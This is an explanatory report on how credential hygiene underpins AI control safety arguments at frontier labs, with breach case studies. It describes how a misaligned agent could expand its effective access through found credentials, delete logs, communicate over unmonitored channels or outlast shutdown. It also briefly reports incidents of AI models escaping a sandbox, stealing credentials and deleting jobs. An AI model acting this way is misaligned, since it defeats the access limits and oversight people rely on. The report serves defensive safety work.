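# Credential hygiene in frontier AI labs and the safety arguments that depend on it

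## Credentials and the idea of controlling an untrusted AI

Credential hygiene is the day-to-day management of the passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to prove to computer systems who they are or what they may do. Security teams have long practised it to guard against outside attackers and dishonest staff. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now have another reason to practise it. They give their own models access to internal systems without fully trusting them. They justify this partly on the grounds that the models' access is limited, and those limits depend largely on credentials.

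### Control arguments

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how regulators in industries such as nuclear power and rail must approve a safety case before they grant a licence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out what one might look like for advanced AI and sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. In an inability argument, the developer shows that the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the AI could do great harm but shows that it will behave as intended. Deference arguments, meant for much more powerful systems, rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust.

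In the fourth kind, the control argument, the developer argues that the AI is safe to use even if it is misaligned, because limits, monitoring and human response would stop serious harm. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls such safeguards "AI control". The developer first lists the restrictions on the AI, then shows that the AI cannot evade them. For the second step, Clymer and colleagues ask developers to assume that some models will pursue the best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. A red team, people who play the attacker, tries to find those strategies and to show that none of them works against the restrictions.

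A control argument therefore depends on evidence about the systems around the model as much as on evidence about the model itself. A badly configured server can invalidate a control argument without affecting an argument that the model is trustworthy.

Developers need control arguments because the alternatives are becoming less adequate. An inability argument no longer holds once a model becomes capable enough, and Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on control next. Evidence of alignment is not strong enough to establish safety on its own. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

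The need for control is greatest inside AI companies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it, and argues that the most advanced systems will be used this way first. It adds that a model in internal use may have different safeguards and permissions from the version customers get. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company now routinely gives its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

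Google DeepMind treats untrusted AI agents as a company would treat a potential rogue employee who already has access to the office. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes training for alignment as the primary defence and control as an additional layer, and compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with a second set of pedals. However, an agent may act far faster than an employee and at greater scale, as Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) notes. An agent can also be dangerous without malice. When DeepMind's monitoring prototype reviewed a million coding tasks, most of the events it flagged came from agents misreading instructions or being too eager to finish the job.

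In practice, developers combine these kinds of argument. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 presents evidence that its models are not severely misaligned, along with a separate chain of claims about catching them if they are. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post summarising the report, describes the chain for harm that staff could still reverse: a misbehaving model would probably try more than once, many of the attempts would happen where monitors are watching, the monitors would probably detect at least one, and the company would then probably stop the harm. Each claim assumes something about infrastructure, whether limited access, a complete record, protected oversight, separate runs or a working shutdown. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to justify their claims about the deployment setting before addressing the AI's behaviour, and those claims have to cover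 the state of the company's credentials.

### Authentication, authorization and the kinds of credential

An ordinary task shows where an AI agent needs credentials. Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a hybrid of a language model and conventional software, in which the model plans the steps and tools carry them out by, for example, reading files or running commands. This agent has to read one code repository, which stores a program's source code and its history. It also has to install one package, a piece of ready-made code that the program depends on, from the company's internal package registry. It runs its commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

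When the agent requests a file, the repository server has to verify who sent the request (authentication) and decide whether that party may read the repository (authorization). A company can get authentication right and authorization wrong, for instance by correctly identifying the agent but letting it read every repository the company has. NIST, the US standards agency, treats the two as separate problems for AI agents. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks what strong authentication would mean for an agent and how companies should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys.

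Credentials differ mainly in what happens when someone copies them. Anyone who copies a password, an API key or a bearer token can generally use it, unless the service makes a further check. A password is a string that a person types. An API key is a long random string that a program sends with each request to a service's API, the interface through which programs call the service. The service looks up the key to find the account and its permissions. A bearer token works for whoever presents it, and services often issue one after a login and give it an expiry time.

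The holder of a signing key uses it to compute a signature on a message or file. Others verify the signature with a matching public key, so the holder never has to send the signing key to anyone. A certificate is a statement from a trusted authority that a given public key belongs to a given server or program. The certificate can be public, but the matching private key must stay secret.

The engineer has a human account and can confirm a login on a phone. A service account belongs to a program, which cannot do that and usually proves its identity with a stored secret or a credential that its machine supplies. Agents fit neither category well, because they are programs that act on a person's behalf. Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's, and suspects the answer is a blend. If the agent uses the engineer's login, the repository server cannot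 tell the two apart. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for agent logins, classes this failure as missing attribution. NIST's project starts from the premise that companies should treat agents as identifiable entities and stop running them as anonymous automation under shared credentials, according to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

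For the failing test, the full list of credentials is longer than the task would suggest.

| Credential | Kind | What it opens or proves | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's login | Password plus a second check | Everything the engineer may do | The engineer |
| Model key | API key | Calls to the model that drives the agent | The software that runs the agent |
| Repository token | Bearer token | Reading the one repository | The agent, or a go-between, during the task |
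| Registry token | Bearer token or API key | Downloading packages | The installer, for a minute or two |
| Registry certificate | Certificate | Proves that the installer has reached the real registry | Anyone may see it; the registry keeps its private key |
| Package signing key | Signing key | Publishing packages that others accept as genuine | The publisher; the installer needs only the public key |
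| Machine identity | Service account credential | Cloud services that the host machine uses | The host machine |

The agent needs the repository token and the registry token for its two jobs. It doesn't need the engineer's login, but it may be able to access it if it runs on the engineer's laptop. Commercial products try to limit the credentials an agent can access. The cloud version of OpenAI's coding agent Codex installs packages in a set-up phase, and OpenAI removes the configured secrets before the agent starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy for the web version of Claude Code. The sandbox holds only a narrow credential, which the proxy checks before supplying the real one for the repository. The package is also a risk because it is other people's code, and Anthropic lists harmful packages among the dangers that a sandbox limits.

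### Where secrets sit

Programs need access to their secrets, and the simplest place to store them is a file, such as a settings file in the engineer's home directory or in the repository. Anyone who copies the repository then gets any secrets stored in it. Programmers also use environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. These keep secrets out of the source code, but any programs that the first one launches normally inherit them.

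A secrets manager, also called a vault, is a service that stores secrets in encrypted form, releases them to programs that authenticate themselves, and can log each release. It does not protect a secret after releasing it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns developers that code written by an agent can read any credentials in its environment, including secrets that a program has fetched from a manager and placed there. A more thorough remedy is to keep the secret out of that environment. Anthropic's *Secure deployment* recommends a proxy that adds the key to each request, so that the agent can call the service without seeing the key.

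*Agent Authenticator* cites a 2026 survey that counted 28.65 million secrets newly leaked in 2025 on the public part of GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Of these, 24,008 were in configuration files for MCP, a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools, and 2,117 of those were valid.

The agent in the example has permission to read one repository. If an old settings file there contains a database password, the agent can reach the database too. An agent's effective access is everything it can reach, including through credentials it finds. Security specialists call moving from one compromised system to another "lateral movement", and it usually relies on credentials found on the first system.

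### Five properties of good hygiene

Five properties limit the harm a credential can do in the wrong hands: short lifetime, narrow scope, a single holder, safe storage and quick revocation. Published guidance for AI agents agrees on most of them. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens tied to a single task, retrieving credentials from a vault, and continuous rotation (replacing credentials with new ones) and revocation (cancelling them).

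A credential with a short lifetime soon expires by itself. If a repository token lasts an hour, a copy left in a log file is worthless the next day. The cyber agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand recommend short-lived credentials in their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), as CyberScoop reported. But static credentials are still common. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, a protocol for granting a program limited access without giving it a password.

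A credential has narrow scope when it allows access only to the systems and actions that the task requires. For the failing test, that means reading one repository and changing nothing. Narrow scope can limit the harm from an exposed credential. For example, code inside an OpenAI sandbox can read the key that connects the sandbox to OpenAI's service, but OpenAI has restricted the key to that connection.

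A credential has one holder when only a single program, or better, a single run of that program, uses it. Each entry in the repository's log then identifies one agent on one task. If forty agents share a token, the log shows only that one of the forty read the file, and the security team cannot revoke one agent's access without cutting off the other thirty-nine.

Safe storage keeps the credential out of reach of everything that does not need it. This property is attractive for a control argument because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Anthropic reasons that if credentials never enter the sandbox, no careless user, inventive model or outside attacker can take them out of it.

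Quick revocation means the developer can cancel a credential within minutes and know that it has stopped working everywhere. This requires an up-to-date record of which credentials exist and what relies on them. In Anthropic's desktop product Claude Cowork, each session gets its own token with reduced access, and revoking that token doesn't affect the user's login.

The properties can partly compensate for one another. A token that expires in ten minutes hardly needs to be revoked, and a leaked key that opens only one harmless function does little harm. But a fast agent with an administrator's token can do serious harm in an hour, so a short lifetime is a poor substitute for narrow scope.

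### Neighbouring safeguards

Network isolation limits which addresses a machine can contact, while credentials determine what it can do once connected. A sandbox with no internet connection may still hold a token for many of the company's internal systems. An agent with properly restricted credentials but an open internet connection could send source code it is allowed to read to anyone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the two kinds of measure separately. The company blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, and it also cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to sensitive systems.

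Patching repairs flaws in software, which matters a great deal for sandboxes. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability. But patching offers little protection against unauthorized use of a valid credential, because the system that accepts the credential is working as designed.

Credential hygiene is one of several ways to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In its April 2026 alignment risk update, Anthropic gives weight security its own heading beside sandboxing. A lab could guard its weights very well and still leave a model able to alter training code, delete monitoring logs or start new jobs, if the model could read the credentials for those systems.

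## What a control argument assumes about infrastructure

A control argument relies on the systems around the model, so it holds only for the setting the developer describes. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, published by the UK AI Security Institute) bases its conclusion partly on the claim that control measures work at least as well in deployment as in testing.

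### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose a company wants its coding agent to work unattended for six months. Its control argument would run roughly as follows:

1. The agent may be misaligned, in which case it will look for the best available way to cause serious harm.
2. It can reach only the systems on the company's list (limited access).
3. Everything consequential that it does appears in a record, under the right name (complete record).
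4. It cannot alter the record, the monitors or the rules that restrict it (protected oversight).
5. One run of the agent cannot secretly help another (separate runs).
6. Staff who decide to stop the agent can do so before the harm becomes irreversible (working shutdown).
7. When a red team played the agent under these conditions, it almost never succeeded.
8. The chance of serious harm over the six months is therefore low.

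The red team's result comes from experiments, but the five assumptions before it are about the company's own computers, so experiments in a purpose-built environment cannot confirm them. One of these assumptions is that an agent can run commands only on one designated machine. This is true in a test because the testers built the environment that way, but in the company's real infrastructure it is true only if nothing on that machine gives the agent access to another.

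Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reach a similar list by starting from loss of control. They define it, inside an AI company, as the state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Constraining the AI requires limited access, auditing it requires a complete record, and halting it requires a working shutdown mechanism. To reverse a change, staff must know what the AI altered and still be able to undo it. Protected oversight and separate runs matter because a misaligned AI might work against these measures.

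### Limited access and effective access

A company's list of permissions normally shows granted access, which is what someone deliberately allowed the agent to do. The control argument needs a limit on effective access, which also includes what the agent can reach with credentials it finds. Analysts can work out effective access by starting with the granted systems, adding every system that a credential readable there would open, and repeating with the larger set until a round adds nothing new.

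In this invented example, the company has granted the agent two systems, a code repository and a package registry.

| Round | Where the agent can read | Credential it finds there | What the credential opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The repository | A password in an old settings file | A test database |
| 2 | The test database | A token saved by a nightly job | The build server |
| 3 | The build server | The server's own service account | Log storage, with permission to delete |
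| 4 | The log storage | None | Nothing new |

The agent can reach five systems, but a reviewer who checks its permissions will find only the two it was granted. Each of the other credentials it can use once had a legitimate purpose. Blocking any one of them would reduce the number of systems the agent can reach. If the database password had expired, or if someone had moved it out of the repository, the agent would have been limited to the two systems it was granted. Limiting access therefore depends on giving credentials narrow scope and storing them safely, with short lifetimes as a backstop.

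Effective access measures what an agent could reach, which may be far more than it uses. An agent might recognise a stray password that an ordinary script would ignore, and work out what it opens. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes an agent's effective capabilities as the product of its tool access and its reasoning ability, which makes the boundaries of its privileges harder to predict. Effective access is the right measure for a control argument because such an argument assumes that the agent will pursue the best strategy it has.

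If the assumption is false, the red team has tested the wrong set of actions. In the example, its result would cover attacks through two systems but not the other three. Such gaps do occur. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) examined two systems, and both let agents run arbitrary code with excessive privileges and unrestricted file access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic sandboxes only some of its internal agents.

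An agent with broad access can do great damage without any cunning. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm. In 2012 a faulty software release there sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The paper attributes the damage to access to a privileged pathway and the failure of ordinary controls.

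### Complete record and protected oversight

A complete record depends most on each credential having only one holder, because a server logs an action under whatever identity is attached to the request. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes academic proposals for agent identifiers, activity logs and agent-specific credentials, all of which tie an agent to a user or deployer.

Gaps in the record limit what monitoring can catch. If a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions it sees, but the record holds only 90% of what agents did, the monitor catches about 81% of all harmful actions, or less if harmful actions are more common in the missing tenth. A gap of that size is realistic. Charnock and colleagues report that investigators of the July 2026 incident at OpenAI estimated that around 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts, because containers had reset and some runs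 had ended early. OpenAI had put the share of traffic outside its monitoring at under 0.1%, but the relevant monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations involved. The company has since widened its monitoring requirements.

Without a record, staff also cannot determine afterwards what an agent was trying to do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report, describes an agent that deleted many jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company cannot confirm this because its monitoring did not cover the agent. Anthropic has expanded its offline monitoring, which reviews activity after the fact, to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

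Protected oversight requires that no credential within the agent's reach can alter the monitors, logs, alerts or the agent's own permissions, and that administrators store the credentials that can do so elsewhere. If this assumption fails, staff can no longer trust the evidence for the other assumptions. The agent in the table ends up able to delete logs. After that, a week without alerts could mean that it behaved well or that it deleted the entries, and staff could not tell which. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks on the assurance infrastructure as a separate route to harm.

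People can also undermine oversight by accident. From May 2025 to April 2026, a single setting at Anthropic switched off the filters that block dangerous biology requests for all traffic from its human-feedback contractors. The setting also stopped the company from logging the filters' warnings, so it had no alerts to review.

Much of the work on control assumes that AIs do not build the systems that restrict them. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* states this openly. Most of its author's threat modelling treats AIs as users of a computing cluster, with roughly a human researcher's permissions, while the infrastructure enforces the limits. The paper predicts a much more dangerous situation, with a large additional attack surface, if AIs come to rewrite the job scheduler or the network software. The assumption may not last,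 since AI now writes most of the leading labs' code.

### Separate runs and working shutdown

A company may run thousands of copies of an agent. If a red team tests one run at a time, its result applies to the whole fleet only if runs pass no information, credentials or unfinished work to one another except through channels the company watches. To keep runs separate, each needs its own credentials, which should expire when the run ends. When runs share a token that can write to common storage, one can leave material there for the next, and each may look harmless by itself. The red team's figure for a single run would then be a poor measure of what the fleet could do together. The need for repeated attempts would also offer less protection, because runs that learn from one another need fewer tries.

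Commercial pressure works against keeping AI agents separate. Redwood Research points out that isolating agents from each other reduces efficiency, and that they might end up sharing a server or even a user account, which would make the flow of information between them much harder to track. Some sharing is already deliberate, as in an Anthropic research set-up, cited by Carlucci and colleagues, where parallel agents work in independent sandboxes but exchange findings and code. A control argument therefore has to assume that agents do not communicate unobserved. Anthropic argues that the available channels are text-based and monitored, but it concedes that models will discover unmonitored ones.

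To shut down an agent, the company needs a list of the credentials to revoke and a way to revoke them quickly. Ending the agent's process is not enough if a job it started keeps running under a service account. Short credential lifetimes also help. If the shutdown fails, monitoring can alert staff to the harm but cannot prevent it.

A shutdown can also work perfectly but come too late. Carlucci and colleagues trace late stop commands to slow decision procedures and to signals that get delayed or lost on the way to the person in charge. They cite a 30-minute delay before OpenAI's system reviews internal coding sessions, which would have used up most of the 45 minutes in the Knight Capital case. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained an API key that gave access to several Anthropic models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic contained the problem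 within 90 minutes of learning about it, but detection was slow, and one of the models had been reachable for about two weeks.

### The conditional-risk bound

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to read a low risk estimate when the argument behind it may be flawed. An expert's calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is sound, but a decision maker needs a probability that also accounts for the chance that it is unsound. The same reasoning applies to a control argument, whose risk estimate is conditional on the five assumptions.

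Let H be serious harm during the six months, and let B mean that all five assumptions hold throughout. Then:

P(H) = P(H given B) × P(B) + P(H given not B) × P(not B)

Neither P(B) nor P(H given not B) can exceed 1, so:

P(H) ≤ P(H given B) + P(not B)

Suppose the red team's tests support a 1% bound on serious harm if the infrastructure assumptions hold, and there is a 3% chance that at least one of them fails. The overall bound is then about 4%. Improving the monitors until the first figure drops to 0.1% would lower the overall bound only to 3.1%, and even perfect monitors would leave it at 3%. With the original monitors, cutting the chance of an infrastructure failure from 3% to 1% would lower it to 2%. The testers took these assumptions for granted, so their results cannot lower the chance that one is false.

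The 3% might come from five assumptions that each have a 0.6% chance of failing, because the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual chances. If the assumptions tend to fail together, for example because one credential opens many systems, the chance of any failure is smaller than that sum, but each failure is more dangerous because fewer safeguards remain.

The bound may be well above the true risk, because it treats every failure of B as a disaster. A gap in the logs may do no harm if the agent's access stays limited. If only one failure in ten led to serious harm, the total would be about 1.3%. A developer could defend such a figure with separate evidence that the model is well aligned, and Ord and colleagues agree that a second, independent argument can shrink the remaining risk. But if the developer judges the model's behaviour from the same incomplete logs,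 the second argument is not independent, because it shares a weakness with the first.

The correction can be large relative to the claimed risk when that risk is tiny. *Probing the Improbable* gives the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times higher than claimed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to the Large Hadron Collider and concludes that the upper bound on its risk consists mostly of the chance that the safety assessment is wrong. The correction matters less when the claimed risk is already high. If credential risk adds 3 percentage points, a developer's bound of 30% rises only to 33%, but a bound of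 0.1% rises to 3.1%, nearly all of it from credentials.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for risk estimates in general, a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than stated. When the estimate is close to zero, however, almost any other value is higher.

The weak point of the calculation is the figure for P(not B). For scientific papers, Ord and colleagues had a rough guide from one study, which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% deserve retraction after correcting for uneven scrutiny. No comparable public figure exists for credential failures inside AI labs. Carlucci and colleagues decline to estimate how likely the hazards they describe are, because the necessary operational data is not public. The 3% used here is illustrative.

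### Whether the assumptions are silent

Developers and researchers do state some of these assumptions. Korbak and colleagues list the match between testing and deployment among the claims their case depends on. Redwood Research states its assumption about permissions. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says it will discuss its security controls and deployment safeguards as well as its models. Its report that month on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview both list internal monitoring and security controls as current mitigations. Anthropic's August report names ten controls that protect model weights, including network segmentation and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud identities.

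These documents state the assumptions in general terms and often omit the detail an outsider would need to check them. The public version of the August report redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. A list of controls also doesn't show whether a file on an agent's machine contains a working password. Carlucci and colleagues found fairly extensive public documentation of access controls and sandboxing, but much less on who writes and maintains the access policies and who has the authority to pause an AI's use. They caution that the companies may have people in these roles whom published documents don't mention.

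Other kinds of safety case can be even vaguer. Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's case, which argues from inability and so relies less on infrastructure, and found no model of the system under assessment. The case applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that included all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. They recommend that reviewers obtain the models of the system and its environment that the developer assumed, explicitly or implicitly.

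So the charge of silence holds for the condition of particular credentials and fails for the broader assumptions.

### Relying on another team's security work

A researcher who tests monitors cannot also audit every password in the company. Engineers routinely depend on one another's work, and a conditional result such as "if the infrastructure is sound, the risk is below 1%" is legitimate and useful. This division of labour is not new, as safety cases and security cases have traditionally been separate fields, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In their work on understanding, Barrett and colleagues also allow simplifications in a safety case if someone shows they are "true enough" for the decision being made.

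This is a good defence of the research, but a decision to deploy also requires someone to claim that B is true, with evidence, and someone to add the two figures together. Otherwise the company may treat the 1% as its total risk when no team has taken responsibility for the other 3%.

The security team may also have prepared for a different adversary than the one the control argument considers. Anthropic designed its protections for model weights to withstand criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, and it places sophisticated insiders out of scope. A capable, misaligned model with broad internal access arguably resembles a sophisticated insider more than any of the attackers in scope. Protections against weight theft could therefore meet Anthropic's standard and still be weaker than the control argument needs.

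The study of understanding suggests that companies building on frontier AI would benefit from component safety cases, which cover only the model, to use in their own control arguments. Developers do not currently supply them. A lab's security team could help by writing a similar handover document for infrastructure, stating which credentials an agent can read, what each one gives access to and how quickly staff can revoke it.

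Such a document would go out of date. Carlucci and colleagues describe how exceptions to permissions can pile up over months, each reasonable when it was granted. The people who set a company's policies shape the agent's sandbox, the review of its code and the alert thresholds, so pressure for productivity can loosen all of these safeguards at once. For this reason Charnock and colleagues want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies continuously, with access like an employee's. Among other things, the evaluators would test whether agents can obtain credentials, computing power or data beyond what their tasks require. In the first trial of the idea, in early 2026, one person from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks at Anthropic and examined only part of its agent monitoring.

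## Passwords and keys that do not expire

In the invented company above, the agent extended its access from two systems to five because a password in an old settings file still worked. The password was a static credential, which stays valid until someone changes or cancels it. Most passwords, API keys and signing keys are static unless a company arranges otherwise. A short-lived credential expires by itself, usually within minutes or hours, and a program that still needs access has to request a new one.

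### The exposure window

The exposure window of a leaked credential is the time from the leak until the credential expires or someone revokes it. If a one-hour token leaks twenty minutes after a server issues it, the window is at most forty minutes, even if nobody notices the leak. If an API key leaks and nobody ever rotates it, the window stays open until someone discovers the leak and revokes the key, which may never happen. Replacing the key every quarter caps the window at about three months.

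The average number of leaked credentials that still work at any moment across a company is the rate of leaks multiplied by the average time a credential keeps working after it leaks. With ten leaks a year and an average of four years, about forty leaked keys work at any given time. If staff leaked one-hour tokens just as often, and each kept working for half an hour on average after leaking, the company would have a total of five hours of exposure a year.

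### The Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group with suspected ties to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft email accounts at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, found in its official *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. The key let the group make its own login tokens, which Microsoft's email service accepted as genuine.

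Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. Staff rotated keys by hand in its consumer login system, which was over 20 years old. After this manual process contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped rotating those keys altogether. It had already automated rotation in its newer system for businesses and intended to do the same for consumers, but had not yet done so. It also had no automatic alert for ageing keys. Microsoft cancelled the key in June 2023, 27 months after the planned date.

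The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. In its view, the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued manual rotation, finished automating it or set up alerts for old keys. The intruders also relied on a separate flaw in how the email service checked tokens, which let a consumer key open business email. Without that flaw, the Board found, the intrusion would not have reached the State Department or any other business or government customer.

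Nobody can calculate the exposure window, because Microsoft does not know how or when the group obtained the key. The company investigated 46 hypotheses and suspects the theft is linked to the same group's intrusion into its corporate network between April and August 2021, but it has no specific evidence of this. If that suspicion is correct, the group stole the key after the date Microsoft had planned to retire it, and retiring it on schedule would have made the theft useless.

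### The Snowflake customers

Snowflake runs a cloud service where companies store and analyse data. From April 2024, a criminal group logged in to customers' accounts with stolen passwords, copied their data and tried to extort many of them. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, warned that the campaign had affected more than 160 customers, including Santander and Ticketmaster, according to Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree*.

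Most of the passwords came from infostealers, malware that collects saved passwords and other data from infected computers. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) describes infections on the work and home computers of employees and contractors, some of whom also used the machines for gaming and pirated software. The oldest password the group used came from an infection in November 2020. It had been exposed for about 41 months when the thefts began, roughly 30,000 times the life of a one-hour token. Mandiant found nothing especially novel or sophisticated in the group's methods.

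The affected accounts shared three weaknesses, according to Mandiant findings reported by Cybersecurity Dive: they did not require a second login factor, the stolen passwords were still valid, and the customers had not restricted logins to trusted locations. A second factor would have made most of the passwords useless on their own, however old they were. Snowflake later said it was working on a plan to require stronger controls from its customers.

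Service accounts can't use a second factor of this kind. The nearest equivalent is to tie each token to a private key that stays on one machine, so a copy of the token fails on any other machine. *Agent Authenticator* includes this in its design for AI agents.

### Microsoft's old test account

In January 2024, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that a Russian state-sponsored group had read the email of some of the company's senior leaders and of staff in its cybersecurity and legal teams. The intrusion began in late November 2023, when the group guessed the password of an account in an old test environment. Microsoft detected it on 12 January.

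Midnight Blizzard reached executives' email through a test account. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains that the account had no second factor and that the group used it to take over an old test application. That application still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment, which the group used to give itself access to mailboxes. The guidance doesn't say how old the password was. Because the group guessed it, the exposure window opened only when a guess succeeded. However, a password that never changes gives a patient attacker unlimited time to guess, and this group limited its guesses to avoid detection.

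By March 2024 the group had used the stolen email to reach some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* (2024). It was also trying secrets it had found in the email, some of which customers had shared with Microsoft. Its effective access grew in rounds, much like that of the agent in the invented example.

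This intrusion was outside the Cyber Safety Review Board's review, but the Board cited it as further evidence that Microsoft had not yet given security the necessary priority. According to Microsoft, its current policy would require a second factor if the same team set up the test environment today. That policy had not been applied to the old environment. Microsoft promised to apply its current standards to old systems immediately, even where this disrupted existing work.

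### How common static secrets are

The most detailed public figures are in GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. Every year it scans the changes that programmers publish on GitHub, which came to 1.94 billion in 2025. It recognises keys from known providers by their format and uses machine learning to identify less distinctive secrets, such as passwords. It also filters out strings that only resemble secrets, and it applied the same filter to its data back to 2021 so that the years are comparable.

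GitGuardian counted 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. But the number of published changes grew by about 43%, so leaks per change fell by around 6%. The total also includes secrets that no longer work and others that GitGuardian cannot test.

In January 2026, GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and 64% still worked. Nearly 70% had worked a year earlier, so only about one in twelve of those had since stopped working. GitGuardian reports that 66% of the valid secrets from 2023, 70% of those from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025 also still worked. If the yearly groups are comparable, owners who revoke a leaked secret mostly do so early, and one that still works after a year or two is likely to keep working for much longer.

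These survival rates are harder to inflate than the total, because a key either works or it doesn't. But they cover only secrets that GitGuardian can test, and a working key is not always dangerous. Using its risk models, the company classes about 10% of valid secrets as low-impact, for example because they open only a test system.

It also reports that long-lived secrets made up 60.4% of the policy breaches that one GitGuardian product flagged among its customers. GitGuardian (2026), a later blog post about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models stole credentials from Hugging Face, wrongly describes this figure as the share of identities with long-lived secrets. The post acknowledges that the companies' disclosures don't give the age of the credentials, so the incident is weak evidence about static credentials in particular.

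An AI agent inside a company may also find more secrets than public GitHub data would indicate. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian suggests that programmers are less careful when they believe only colleagues will see their code. Removing secrets from the repositories would not be enough, since 28% of the incidents came entirely from elsewhere, such as chat and ticketing tools.

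The Shai-Hulud 2 malware campaign collected secrets from thousands of computers. GitGuardian analysed the data from 6,943 of them and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Of the affected machines, 59% were servers that build and test software automatically, and companies run some coding agents on servers of this kind. These figures are not specific to AI labs, which may do better or worse.

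Mandiant identified stolen credentials as the way in for 16% of the intrusions it investigated in 2024, up from 10% the year before, while software flaws accounted for 33% (*M-Trends 2025 Report Executive Edition*, 2025). Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that identity compromise underpinned 83% of compromises in the second half of 2025. Mandiant's figures cover only the first point of entry, while Google Cloud's category is much broader and includes phone scams and stolen tokens. Neither company reports how many of the credentials would already have expired under a stricter policy.

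### Issuing credentials on request

The main remedy is to issue credentials when a program needs them instead of storing them. For example, when an agent starts a run to repair a failing test, the platform that launched it signs a statement identifying the agent and its task. A token service verifies the signature with the platform's public key, looks up what the agent may do, and issues a token that can read one repository. The token expires after an hour, so nobody has to remember to revoke it. If the job takes longer, the agent goes through the same check again.

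This arrangement is called federated identity because the token service relies on an identity that another system has already verified. The two systems need no shared secret, so there is no password to leave in a settings file. Metadata services inside cloud machines are a common source of temporary credentials.

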